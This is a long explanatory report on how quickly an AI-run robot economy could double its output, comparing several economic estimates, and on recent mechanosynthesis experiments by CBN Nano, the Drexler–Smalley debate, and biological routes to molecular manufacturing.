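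If demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed at much faster growth in a discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*. He reasoned from combat aircraft in the Second World War that humanoid production might grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, production would rise from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for late 2027 to 200 million a year three years later.

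The wartime record doesn't support three years of tenfold growth. In Denain and Rivière's data, US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year after the shock of war. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, grew 4.65-fold. However, these industries had human managers, and Denain and Rivière deliberately left out superintelligent management and robots that help build robots.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

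Once existing factories can't make enough robots, the robots have to build new factories as well. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast this could go, assuming today's machines and plenty of cheap AI labour.

They put more weight on a comparison between what factories are worth and what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of buildings, equipment and other capital to create $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of its output minus what it bought from other industries. (The paper has "bn" for both figures, evidently a slip for trillions, but the ratio is unaffected.) If all that output took the form of new factories and machines, matching the existing stock would take

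5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive. The calculation also omits the cost of human labour, but they think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh it.

Compounding would shorten the time as well. Machines built in the first month could start building others in the second, and with no delays the doubling time would be 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. Wear would lengthen it, and so would the mines and power stations that supply the factories, since they need more capital for each dollar of output.

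Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, do twice as much in each, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. On Binder's numbers, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

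A robot's payback time is shorter than the time robots need to double, because its price covers only a small share of the factory that made it. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, they have to pay for a new factory out of one year's work. Let *f* be the share of a robot's cost that goes on factories and equipment, and *D* the doubling time in years. Then

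240,000 × *D* = 100,000 × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × 10/*D*].

If *f* is a fifth, *D* is 1.1 years, and if factories and equipment account for the whole cost, *D* is 2.0 years. This matches Davidson and Hadshar's adjusted range of one to two years. They then lower their estimate back to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of today's robot prices.

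The $240,000 figure depends on human wages, and robots would earn less as they became common. Early on, outside money could make up the difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that investors attracted by such returns could finance robots much faster than the robots could pay for themselves, until factories were building as many as they could.

Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling at about a year in the main text, but they end the appendix with "a few years", noting that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. The inconsistency matters because their later calculations start from one year.

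### Counting every industry

Binder's method covers the mines and power stations that the factory comparison leaves out. He uses the US tables behind his solar estimate, which cover 402 industries, and data on the equipment each industry owns. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calls this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

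With the production methods of 2017, and robots in place of workers, output would double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen this to somewhat under two years. A simple formula shows why the effect is moderate. If new capital takes *L* years to build, and the economy would grow at rate *r* without delays, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>.

An economy that would double every year if building took no time has an *r* of 0.69. If everything took a year to build, its growth rate *g* would fall to 0.44, and its doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 19.

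In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder allows production methods to change. Owners could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more labour in place of expensive machines, since robot labour would be cheap. His central estimate of the doubling time then becomes four to eight months. But replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push it closer to two years.

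Growth can be slower in economists' models. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, doubling it in 2.6 years.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Forethought, factory capital before adjustments | 2.1 years |
| Forethought, robot payback with new factories | 1 to 2 years |
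| Binder, 2017 methods, no construction delays | about 1 year |
| Binder, 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder, methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI's growth model, from 80,000 Hours | 2.6 years |

The estimates are close together, but they share the assumption that AI and robots can do essentially all the physical work. Several also use the same kind of US economic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

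Engineering figures provide a more independent check. One reader of the Forethought paper estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and processes 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At those rates, equipment would take between four months and three years to process the energy needed to make its own weight in new equipment.

The same reader cited a 1980 NASA study, which Freitas and Merkle also discuss in their book on self-copying machines. Its planners sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and use lunar soil and sunlight to copy itself in about a year. Nobody built it, so the one-year figure is only a design estimate.

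The lunar factory also shows why closure matters. Its planners expected to import a small share of the parts, such as electronics, from Earth. If that share were 4 percent, the first copy would need 4 tonnes of imports. The tenth doubling would add 512 factories and need about 2,000 tonnes. A robot economy on Earth could also start by relying on existing chip factories, but it would have to build its own before its demand for chips exceeded their output.

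### Why the first doubling takes longest

A yearly doubling time applies to the automated part of the economy, which would start out tiny. Binder models this in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* by letting the existing economy invest a fixed share *s* of its output in the automated sector every year. If the automated sector grows at rate *g*, and each dollar of yearly output takes *κ* dollars of capital, total output doubles after

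*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gκ*/*s*).

If the automated sector doubles every year, *κ* is 1.5 and a tenth of output is invested, total output takes about three and a half years to double. The next doubling takes only a year and a half, because by then the automated sector is as big as the old economy. In Binder's more detailed model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

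### Learning by making

All these estimates hold technology fixed, but manufacturers usually get better with practice. On an experience curve, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Todd uses 20 percent, the figure for solar energy, so the cost halves after about three doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates from several industries of how many times the number of units made must double for costs to halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots, but hasn't published the underlying data. The estimate for the whole economy is three, although this counts doublings of research spending rather than of units made. Davidson and Hadshar assume research would grow in step with the number of robots.

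They also assume that when robots cost half as much to make, their number grows twice as fast. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings in the number of robots. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 years and so on, which stays below six years however many doublings there are.

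Thirty doublings would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 trillion. Davidson and Hadshar think Earth could support about that many if 5 percent of its sunlight powered robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for 30 doublings | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | less than a tenth of a second |
| 3 | 6 years | 17 hours |
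| 5 | 9.8 years | 11 days |
| 10 | 17.5 years | 3 months |

The first row is absurd, so the pattern has to break down somewhere. The second row also conflicts with Binder's minimum of about ten days per doubling for a solar-powered economy. This limit hardly affects the total. If doublings never took less than 11 days, all 30 would still take only about 6.3 years, because the first six take four and a half years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss doubling times of a week, but doublings that last months or years would take up most of the wait for a robot economy. If the first doubling took three years, in line with Forethought's appendix, the total would rise from about six years to 18.

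The assumption that cheaper robots multiply proportionally faster is weaker. Binder found that robots and chips make up so little of an automated economy's output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow its growth. By the same reasoning, halving their cost would barely speed it up. For growth to speed up much, steel, cables, buildings and power stations would also have to become cheaper, and those industries already have vast experience. Reaching 100 million humanoids would take ten doublings from today's total, but at 80 kilograms each they would weigh only 6 percent as much as the cars made in one year, so steelmakers would learn very little from supplying them.

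Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back the rest. If so, growth would be closer to Binder's constant doubling time than to the second row of the table until automated industry was as big as today's industry.

### Whether superintelligence learns faster from each robot

Davidson and Hadshar assume AI as capable as top human experts. When they published the paper online, Kokotajlo argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve its costs, because it would learn more from each unit and need fewer experiments.

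Davidson replied that this would give a one-time gain rather than a steeper curve. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, it would reach monthly doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and then improve at the same rate as before. The curve would be permanently steeper only if the superintelligence's advantage over humans kept growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, which he saw no reason to expect.

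Kokotajlo asked Davidson to imagine ten-year-olds running a robot company. Some problems would defeat them entirely, he argued, so they wouldn't just be a fixed distance behind Tesla. He added that modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first try, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson granted that humans could plateau where a superintelligence would keep improving, and that better ways of organising research might give the superintelligence a 10,000-to-one advantage.

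In Forethought's model, the size of the AI's learning advantage matters more than whether it comes as a one-time gain or a steeper learning curve. With a steeper curve, where the doubling time halves after every two doublings instead of every three, the robot economy grows a billionfold in four years instead of six. A one-time tenfold gain in learning cuts the six years to 2.8, and a 10,000-fold gain cuts them to a little over three months. The last figure is hard to believe, because however much an AI learns from each robot, it still has to pour concrete and wait for machines to arrive, and China's fastest builders need longer than that to build one factory.

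### Mines, money and consumption

One reader objected that mines take much longer to build than factories. Finding a deposit and showing it's worth mining normally takes over a decade, followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson answered that long lead times don't rule out fast growth, because builders can start many mines at once. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to open, builders need to start eight times as much mining capacity as they currently use.

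Binder's answer works for short delays, but longer delays would require starting on far more capacity at once. Allowing for construction time alone would mean starting on six times current capacity, and allowing for planning as well would mean 21 times. Adding a ten-year search for new deposits would raise this to over 20,000 times, so a fast-growing robot economy would have to rely on known deposits. Binder doesn't expect this to stop growth. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth, and there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's. However, cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

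The reader also expected interest rates to soar, which would make mines hard to finance. Davidson replied that robot owners could build mines with machines they already had, and could save money by making less durable equipment. High interest rates would still discourage investments that pay off slowly, which is another reason to expect shortages of new ore before shortages of robots.

Consumption could slow growth much more. Davidson expects a fivefold slowdown if people keep reinvesting only a fifth of output, and even that may be too optimistic. US manufacturing produces $2.6 trillion a year, and a fifth of that is $0.52 trillion. If its $5.4 trillion of capital lasts ten years on average, replacing what wears out costs $0.54 trillion a year, which leaves nothing for growth. Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output. The economy he describes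 still doubles every 20 months if they reinvest half.

Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. That growth would take longer if the remaining task needed rare skills, such as repairing the machines in a chip factory, because most freed workers couldn't do it without training.

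### The pace in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has a faster timetable than any of these estimates. In its scenario, an AI better than any human at AI research appears in September 2027. In the ending where the AI companies keep racing, the robot economy fills its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, less than two and a half years later.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, explains that sceptics expect slow factory construction and regulation to hold back such a transformation. They also expect AI progress to wait for new chip factories. In the scenario, AI progress avoids that second delay because AIs become superintelligent mainly by using existing chips more efficiently. Superintelligent AIs therefore manage the robots from the start.

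Kokotajlo guessed that Forethought's forecast was two to four times slower than the scenario. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, the 30 doublings in Forethought's model would take 2.8 years, which roughly matches the scenario's pace. But the first doubling would also have to take less than six months, when most factories, mines and power lines would still be ones that people had built.

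## Building with single atoms

A robot economy could grow out of existing factories, but molecular machines have no comparable starting point, so the date of the first one depends on mechanosynthesis, the mechanical positioning of reacting molecules that Drexler proposed. For decades, nearly all the evidence about it came from calculations. Between December 2025 and June 2026, an Ottawa company called CBN Nano Technologies described experiments in which molecules designed for the task pulled chosen atoms off a silicon surface and added carbon to it. The results answer some of the chemists' old objections, but the structures are tiny, and the largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms.

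### How a tool leaves its load behind

A factory robot grips a part to pick it up and lets go to put it down. A tool that handles a few atoms can't do this, because it holds them with a chemical bond. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing each one to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away.

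Adding a fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, takes four steps:

1. The tool carries the fragment to the chosen site.
2. It moves closer until the fragment bonds to the surface. The fragment now joins the tool to the surface.
3. It withdraws, which stretches all the bonds in between.
4. One bond breaks, usually the weakest. If this is the bond between tool and fragment, the fragment stays on the surface.

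To remove an atom, the tool starts with an empty, reactive end and must break the bond holding the atom to the surface.

The tool's motion also replaces the heat chemists normally use to start a reaction. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) calculated what happens when a carbon-tipped tool approaches a hydrogen atom on silicon. At first, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (eV). As the tool comes closer, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the hydrogen moves across to a state about 2 eV lower in energy. The CBN team worked at 4.4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, where the typical thermal energy is about 0.0004 eV. Heat would practically never carry an atom over a barrier 3,000 times as high, so the tool's approach has to remove the barrier.

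### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought this kind of control was impossible. He opened his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, by asking how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive, and answered "never". Finney (2001) copied the main argument to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley reasoned that each bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms around it, so a robot arm inserting one atom must control the neighbouring atoms as well. That would take more arms, but the space where the reaction happens is only about a nanometre wide, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atom would bond to the finger and often couldn't be released in the right place.

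Drexler objected that nobody had proposed such fingers. In letters printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he explained that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also make precise products without gripping every atom.

Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and that water-based chemistry can't make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler meant an equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley said, it had "eluded us for centuries".

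Drexler answered that conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, instead of water and random motion. Keeping reactive molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules or the angle of approach, or choose something else to build. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

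Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but none who would endorse Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs water. Drexler also claimed less than his critics assumed, telling Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing doesn't include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. The dispute was therefore about how many reactions would work and how reliably, which only experiments could settle.

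A few experiments had already moved single atoms. In 1990, physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across cold nickel, but xenon barely sticks to anything. A 2003 experiment in Japan, which Rintamaki considers one of the most important in the field, was closer to what Drexler had in mind. The researchers picked single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back using only mechanical force, applied with an atomic force microscope at 78 kelvin. This was early evidence against the sticky fingers objection, though only for silicon on silicon.

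The National Research Council's 2006 review left the question open. In passages quoted by the Nanofactory Collaboration, the reviewers accepted that molecules can assemble themselves into simple materials and devices, but doubted that simple self-assembly could make complicated products, because more parts make errors more likely. They recommended experiments to test the theory of more elaborate methods, and the next year DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for building with probe tips. But according to Rintamaki, almost all federal nanotechnology money went to the chemistry that Smalley favoured.

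### Ten months with diamond

In 2000, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began what became the Nanofactory Collaboration. They chose diamond for its strength and stiffness. According to titotal, they hoped to have many tools building complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

One of their early studies simulated a single step, placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool was a molecular cage that held the pair with either two germanium atoms or two silicon atoms. Bonding the pair to the diamond was easy and released about 3 eV. Withdrawing the tool took about 5 eV, which a mechanical pull could supply. But the energy was lower if the pair left with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair there four times out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time.

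A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but didn't feel expert enough to reject the result. Five runs are too few to give a precise failure rate, but the two simulations gave conflicting results on whether the most basic step would normally work.

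The first study also found that two tools that met face to face would fuse, and that a tool that touched another's side would pull off hydrogen atoms and spoil its own load. By 2007, the Collaboration had analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine types of tool, which together were meant to build diamond, carbon nanotubes and more of the same tools. All of this work was computational.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, agreed to try the experiments although he had publicly doubted the whole scheme. He had called even the basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible", asking, for example, how one tool would find another to prepare it for use. The project started in October 2008 with $3 million for five years.

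Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurry images. He told titotal that the main problem was the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon forms large flat terraces after an electric current heats it to about 1,200 °C. The team never placed any carbon on diamond. It switched to silicon, where it built a mechanical switch that a tip could flip.

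The team failed before it could try the reactions, so its failure is weak evidence against the chemistry. It is better evidence that practical problems can stop a plan that looks complete on paper. titotal points out that theorists would easily miss a problem like the damaged tips, and that the calculations about the best tool were useless while nobody could see the surface.

Some of this research continued in patent applications after the last academic papers appeared in 2011, according to Damian Allis, who now works at CBN. In 2023, titotal judged the research "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing pace. Allis has since announced CBN's first experimental paper, Huff, Blue and colleagues (2025), *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, which showed how to stand reactive molecules upright on silicon. Freitas and Merkle co-authored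 the three papers that followed.

### Turning the microscope upside down

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so scanning the tip back and forth produces a map that shows single atoms. The tip has a serious weakness as a building tool, because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

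CBN's inverted-mode microscope swaps the positions of the tool and the building site. Its moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Five minutes at 1,200 °C cleans and blunts the point, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide with its atoms in regular rows. This terrace is the building site. Opposite it, tall molecules scattered over a flat piece of silicon serve as the tools. As the pyramid sweeps across, each molecule acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace.

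This arrangement makes the tools much more predictable, because chemists can make large numbers of identical molecules. Some land on the silicon in the wrong position, but these produce fainter images, so the operators can avoid them. When a tool is used up, the operators move to another one and find the same spot on the terrace. Barrera and colleagues also tried shaping the silicon tip inside the microscope with voltage and contact, but that took from a few hours to a month. They can reheat a pyramid at least a dozen times to get a clean terrace.

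Each tool has about 50 atoms. Three flexible legs bond to the silicon and hold up a rigid cage. The cage is adamantane, the simplest of the hydrocarbons called diamondoids, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Two more carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them to keep them from reacting too early.

In the first demonstration, the operators covered the terrace with hydrogen and then removed chosen atoms. To remove one, they raised the voltage to knock the iodine off a tool, lined up the exposed carbon with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction. Then they brought the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer, backed off and took an image. If nothing had changed, they tried again, moving 0.05 nanometres closer each time. In one example, the hydrogen came off at 0.35 nanometres, and a second tool then showed a gap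 where it had been. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials.

Physicists had been using electric current to knock hydrogen off silicon since the 1990s. The advance was to do it by motion alone, with a tool of known structure, and then inspect the result.

### Adding carbon

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same tool to add carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between two rows of silicon, leaving two reactive sites. Then they brought up a tool without its iodine. According to their simulations, the outer carbon bonds to one of the sites. As the tool withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the other site, forming a bridge across the trough.

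They repeated this to place nine pairs in an X, the 18-atom pattern. They could also aim a tool at a pair already in place to add two more carbon atoms. This made a chain of four attached to the silicon at both ends, a structure nobody had reported before. The table shows how often each step worked when they built two of these chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
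|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 70 percent chance of finishing both chains without an error.

Of the 351 attempts in the table, 24 failed. In nine, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of depositing its carbon. In one, it seems to have pulled out a silicon atom. Eleven gave one-off results that Cowie and colleagues couldn't explain. The last step also produced the same unwanted structure more than once, possibly because the new carbon joined the neighbouring chain. If crowding caused this, solid objects could be harder to build than these patterns, because nearly every site in a solid has close neighbours.

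The microscope doesn't identify elements, so the team had to infer what it had built. The carbon pairs match simulated images, and colleagues had made the same structure on bare silicon from acetylene. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is a little weaker because its simulated image has a feature that the real image lacks. The team attributes this difference to limited resolution.

Calculated bond strengths wouldn't have predicted this success. In small model molecules, the calculated strength was 5.200 eV for the bond between germanium and carbon and 5.139 eV for the bond between silicon and carbon, so the carbon should more often have left with the tool. But the difference is only about 1 percent, and the models left out most of the surrounding atoms, so the calculation couldn't settle which outcome was more likely. A designer who relied on it could have rejected a tool that works more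 than nine times in ten.

### Removing silicon

Results also depend on how operators prepare the site. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, without a layer of hydrogen to limit where the carbon could bond. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Because the outcomes were so unpredictable, they could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer.

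The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They shortened the legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond holding the carbon pair from 5.21 to 5.49 eV. The new tool pulled out silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin. Working at 77 kelvin is much easier because liquid nitrogen can provide the cooling instead of liquid helium.

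A perfect record over 100 attempts doesn't prove that the tool never fails, because a tool with a 3 percent failure rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. But the new tool was reliable enough for the team to dig an L-shaped pit of about ten atoms. In another experiment, the team noticed a stray silicon atom left on the surface and removed it with another tool, which was a simple form of error correction.

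All this evidence comes from one company, CBN, which wants to commercialise the technology. The Canadian government paid for part of the work. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as intellectual property, although other academics can ask for it. In a 2026 conference abstract, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues list the two 2025 papers as submitted for peer review. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article for readers interested in cryonics, includes independent replication among the field's open questions.

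### What remains of Smalley's case

The CBN results contradict Smalley on two points. A reactive fragment can detach from its tool and stay where the operator put it, and it can do so in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental barriers in these limited systems. The article is sympathetic to Freitas, but the success rates support its conclusion.

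Smalley was closer to the truth when he told Drexler that a tool would need a fairly large group of atoms, arranged in three dimensions, to guide a reaction. CBN's tools fit that description, although they have about 50 atoms, compared with thousands in a typical enzyme. The redesigned tool shows how much the arrangement matters.

His prediction that the list of reliable reactions would be very short has held up so far. CBN's three main papers show four basic operations: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching a carbon pair to silicon, and attaching a carbon pair to another carbon pair. *Mechanosynthesis* reports that the company is now working on fragments that contain hydrogen as well as carbon. The list may grow quickly, since the team turned one operation into another with a fairly small change to the molecule, but it is still far shorter than the 65 sequences in the diamond plan.

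In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty credits Drexler with a "careful and clever choice" of the system in *Nanosystems*, but doubts that the method could make large objects out of arbitrary materials. CBN's results don't resolve these doubts, because it chose one of the best-understood surfaces in physics and built nothing large.

### From 18 atoms to a machine

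Success rates that are impressive in chemistry are much too low for building machines. At 93 percent per step, a builder who corrected no mistakes would complete 100 steps in a row only 0.07 percent of the time. The next table extends this calculation to larger objects, treating each as if it were made entirely of carbon pairs. One pair an hour is an assumed pace for careful manual work. Ten operations a second is the speed of the scanning probe microscope in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's example.

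| Object | Pairs to place | At one pair an hour | At ten pairs a second | Failure rate for an even chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's planetary gear (3,500 atoms) | 1,750 | 73 days | 3 minutes | 1 in 2,500 |
| His assembler arm (4 million atoms) | 2 million | 230 years | 2 days | 1 in 3 million |
| His minimal assembler (20 million atoms) | 10 million | 1,100 years | 12 days | 1 in 14 million |
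| A cubic micrometre of diamond (1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms) | 90 billion | 10 million years | nearly 300 years | 1 in 130 billion |

A single fast instrument could therefore place enough atoms for a minimal assembler in under two weeks. It would never make useful amounts of material, since a cubic micrometre of diamond weighs less than four trillionths of a gram, but it would only need to build one machine that can copy itself. How soon the first such machine is built depends less on speed than on reliability and the range of reactions available.

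A 93 percent success rate would be good enough if the builder could detect and undo every failure. Placing 10 million pairs would then take about 10.8 million attempts, plus the repairs. But nearly every failure would have to be repairable. If one failure in 1,000 were permanent, a permanent failure would occur about once every 14,000 attempts on average. The repair that CBN demonstrated removed a loose silicon atom from a surface, which is probably much easier than replacing a misplaced carbon inside a solid block. Checking each step would also take time, and a microscope that had to image every placement would be far slower than ten operations a second.

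Several other abilities are missing between these experiments and a nanofactory:

- **Reloading the tools.** Each tool delivers one carbon pair and is then used up. The tools have to stand far enough apart for their images not to overlap, and an image can be 100 nanometres wide. One of CBN's microscopes can scan an area of 10 by 7 micrometres, which has room for about 7,000 tools. They could deliver at most 14,000 carbon atoms before somebody had to replace the sample.
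- **Three-dimensional parts.** Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. CBN's four-carbon chains rise slightly above the surface, but they are strings of atoms. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others, and that is what makes it stiff.
- **Working in parallel.** CBN has made arrays of much smaller pyramids, spaced about 4 micrometres apart, to study their shape. Using thousands at once would be difficult because they couldn't all be at the right height. If an array a millimetre wide were tilted by a thousandth of a degree, one edge would be 17 nanometres higher than the other, about 350 times the smallest step in CBN's procedure. Each pyramid would probably need its own motor.
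- **Moving machines.** Rintamaki's five milestones are mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. CBN has clearly reached only the first. Chemists have made molecular motors in solution, but Rintamaki notes that these perform nowhere near as well as the ones Drexler designed.
- **Closure.** CBN's equipment includes a vacuum chamber, a helium cooling system, a furnace and a chemistry laboratory. It can't make any of these, or even one of its own 50-atom tools.

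Freitas tries to connect these steps in a development pathway that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published in 2025, 33 years after *Nanosystems*. The Nanofactory Collaboration calls the pathway the first known effort to describe comprehensively how experiments could lead directly to a working nanofactory. Since 2001, the Collaboration has also kept a list of unsolved technical problems, which it describes as lengthy but "almost certainly incomplete".

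*Nanosystems* leaves important engineering unspecified. Rintamaki says the book's four-million-atom assembler arm is still "not well understood" and suspects that the first assembler would have to be something smaller. Foresight Institute's *the nanotechnology we were promised* notes that a newly invented nanoscale motor, unlike an ordinary one, has no machine to go into, because nobody has routine methods for making such parts in quantity and joining them together. Practical products also tend to need machinery at every size between the molecule and the finished object. The article therefore recommends starting with larger machines and working downwards.

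Drexler had suggested to Smalley that the work should begin with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution, perhaps with help from scanning probes. This would avoid working one molecule at a time, since a single test tube can hold trillions of self-assembling molecules.

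## Building with proteins, DNA and living cells

Every living cell makes its machinery by self-assembly in water, and some bacteria copy themselves this way in about 20 minutes. Cells prove that molecular machines can follow instructions and reproduce, but not that such machines can be dry and stiff or make almost anything, as a nanofactory would. The protein route would use the cell's machinery to build a first set of tools, and then use those to build something much less like a cell.

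### What cells can and can't make

The ribosome is the part of a cell most like Drexler's assembler, and Freitas and Merkle compare the two. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time. Nearly every group of three stands for one of 20 amino acids, which the ribosome adds to a growing chain. The finished chain folds into a protein, whose shape depends on the order of its amino acids. Given different RNA, the same ribosome can make an enzyme, a motor or a structural fibre.

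A bacterial ribosome links amino acids at a rate of up to about 20 a second. Its own proteins contain roughly 7,500, so it could make a full set in a little over six minutes. Enzymes make the RNA that provides most of its weight. A ribosome contains more than 50 different proteins, yet its parts can assemble themselves in a test tube, as Drexler (1981) noted in *Molecular engineering*. *E. coli* can make and assemble all these parts from sugar, ammonia and a few mineral salts.

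But ribosomes make only chains of amino acids. Cells produce everything else indirectly, through enzymes, including wood, bone and the glassy silica shells of some algae. No organism makes steel, computer chips or blocks of diamond. Proteins also rely on weak forces between parts of the chain to stay folded, and heat overcomes them. Some microbes grow at 100 °C, but none could grow at 200 °C. Others survive drying out, but they stop growing until the water returns. Engineers can easily swap one protein for another, but nobody knows how to write a genome that grows into an arbitrary object.

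### From proteins to stiffer machines

Drexler's 1981 paper proposed a way around these limits, in three steps:

1. Engineers design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and bacteria make them.
2. The proteins assemble into machines that hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places.
3. These machines build a new generation out of compact solids, with strong bonds in all three dimensions. The new machines could work in a vacuum or in extreme heat or cold, and could use chemicals that would destroy a protein.

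Yudkowsky has a similar route in mind. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, he calls the biological machines a "first stage nanofactory" and expects them to build the later kind of machine.

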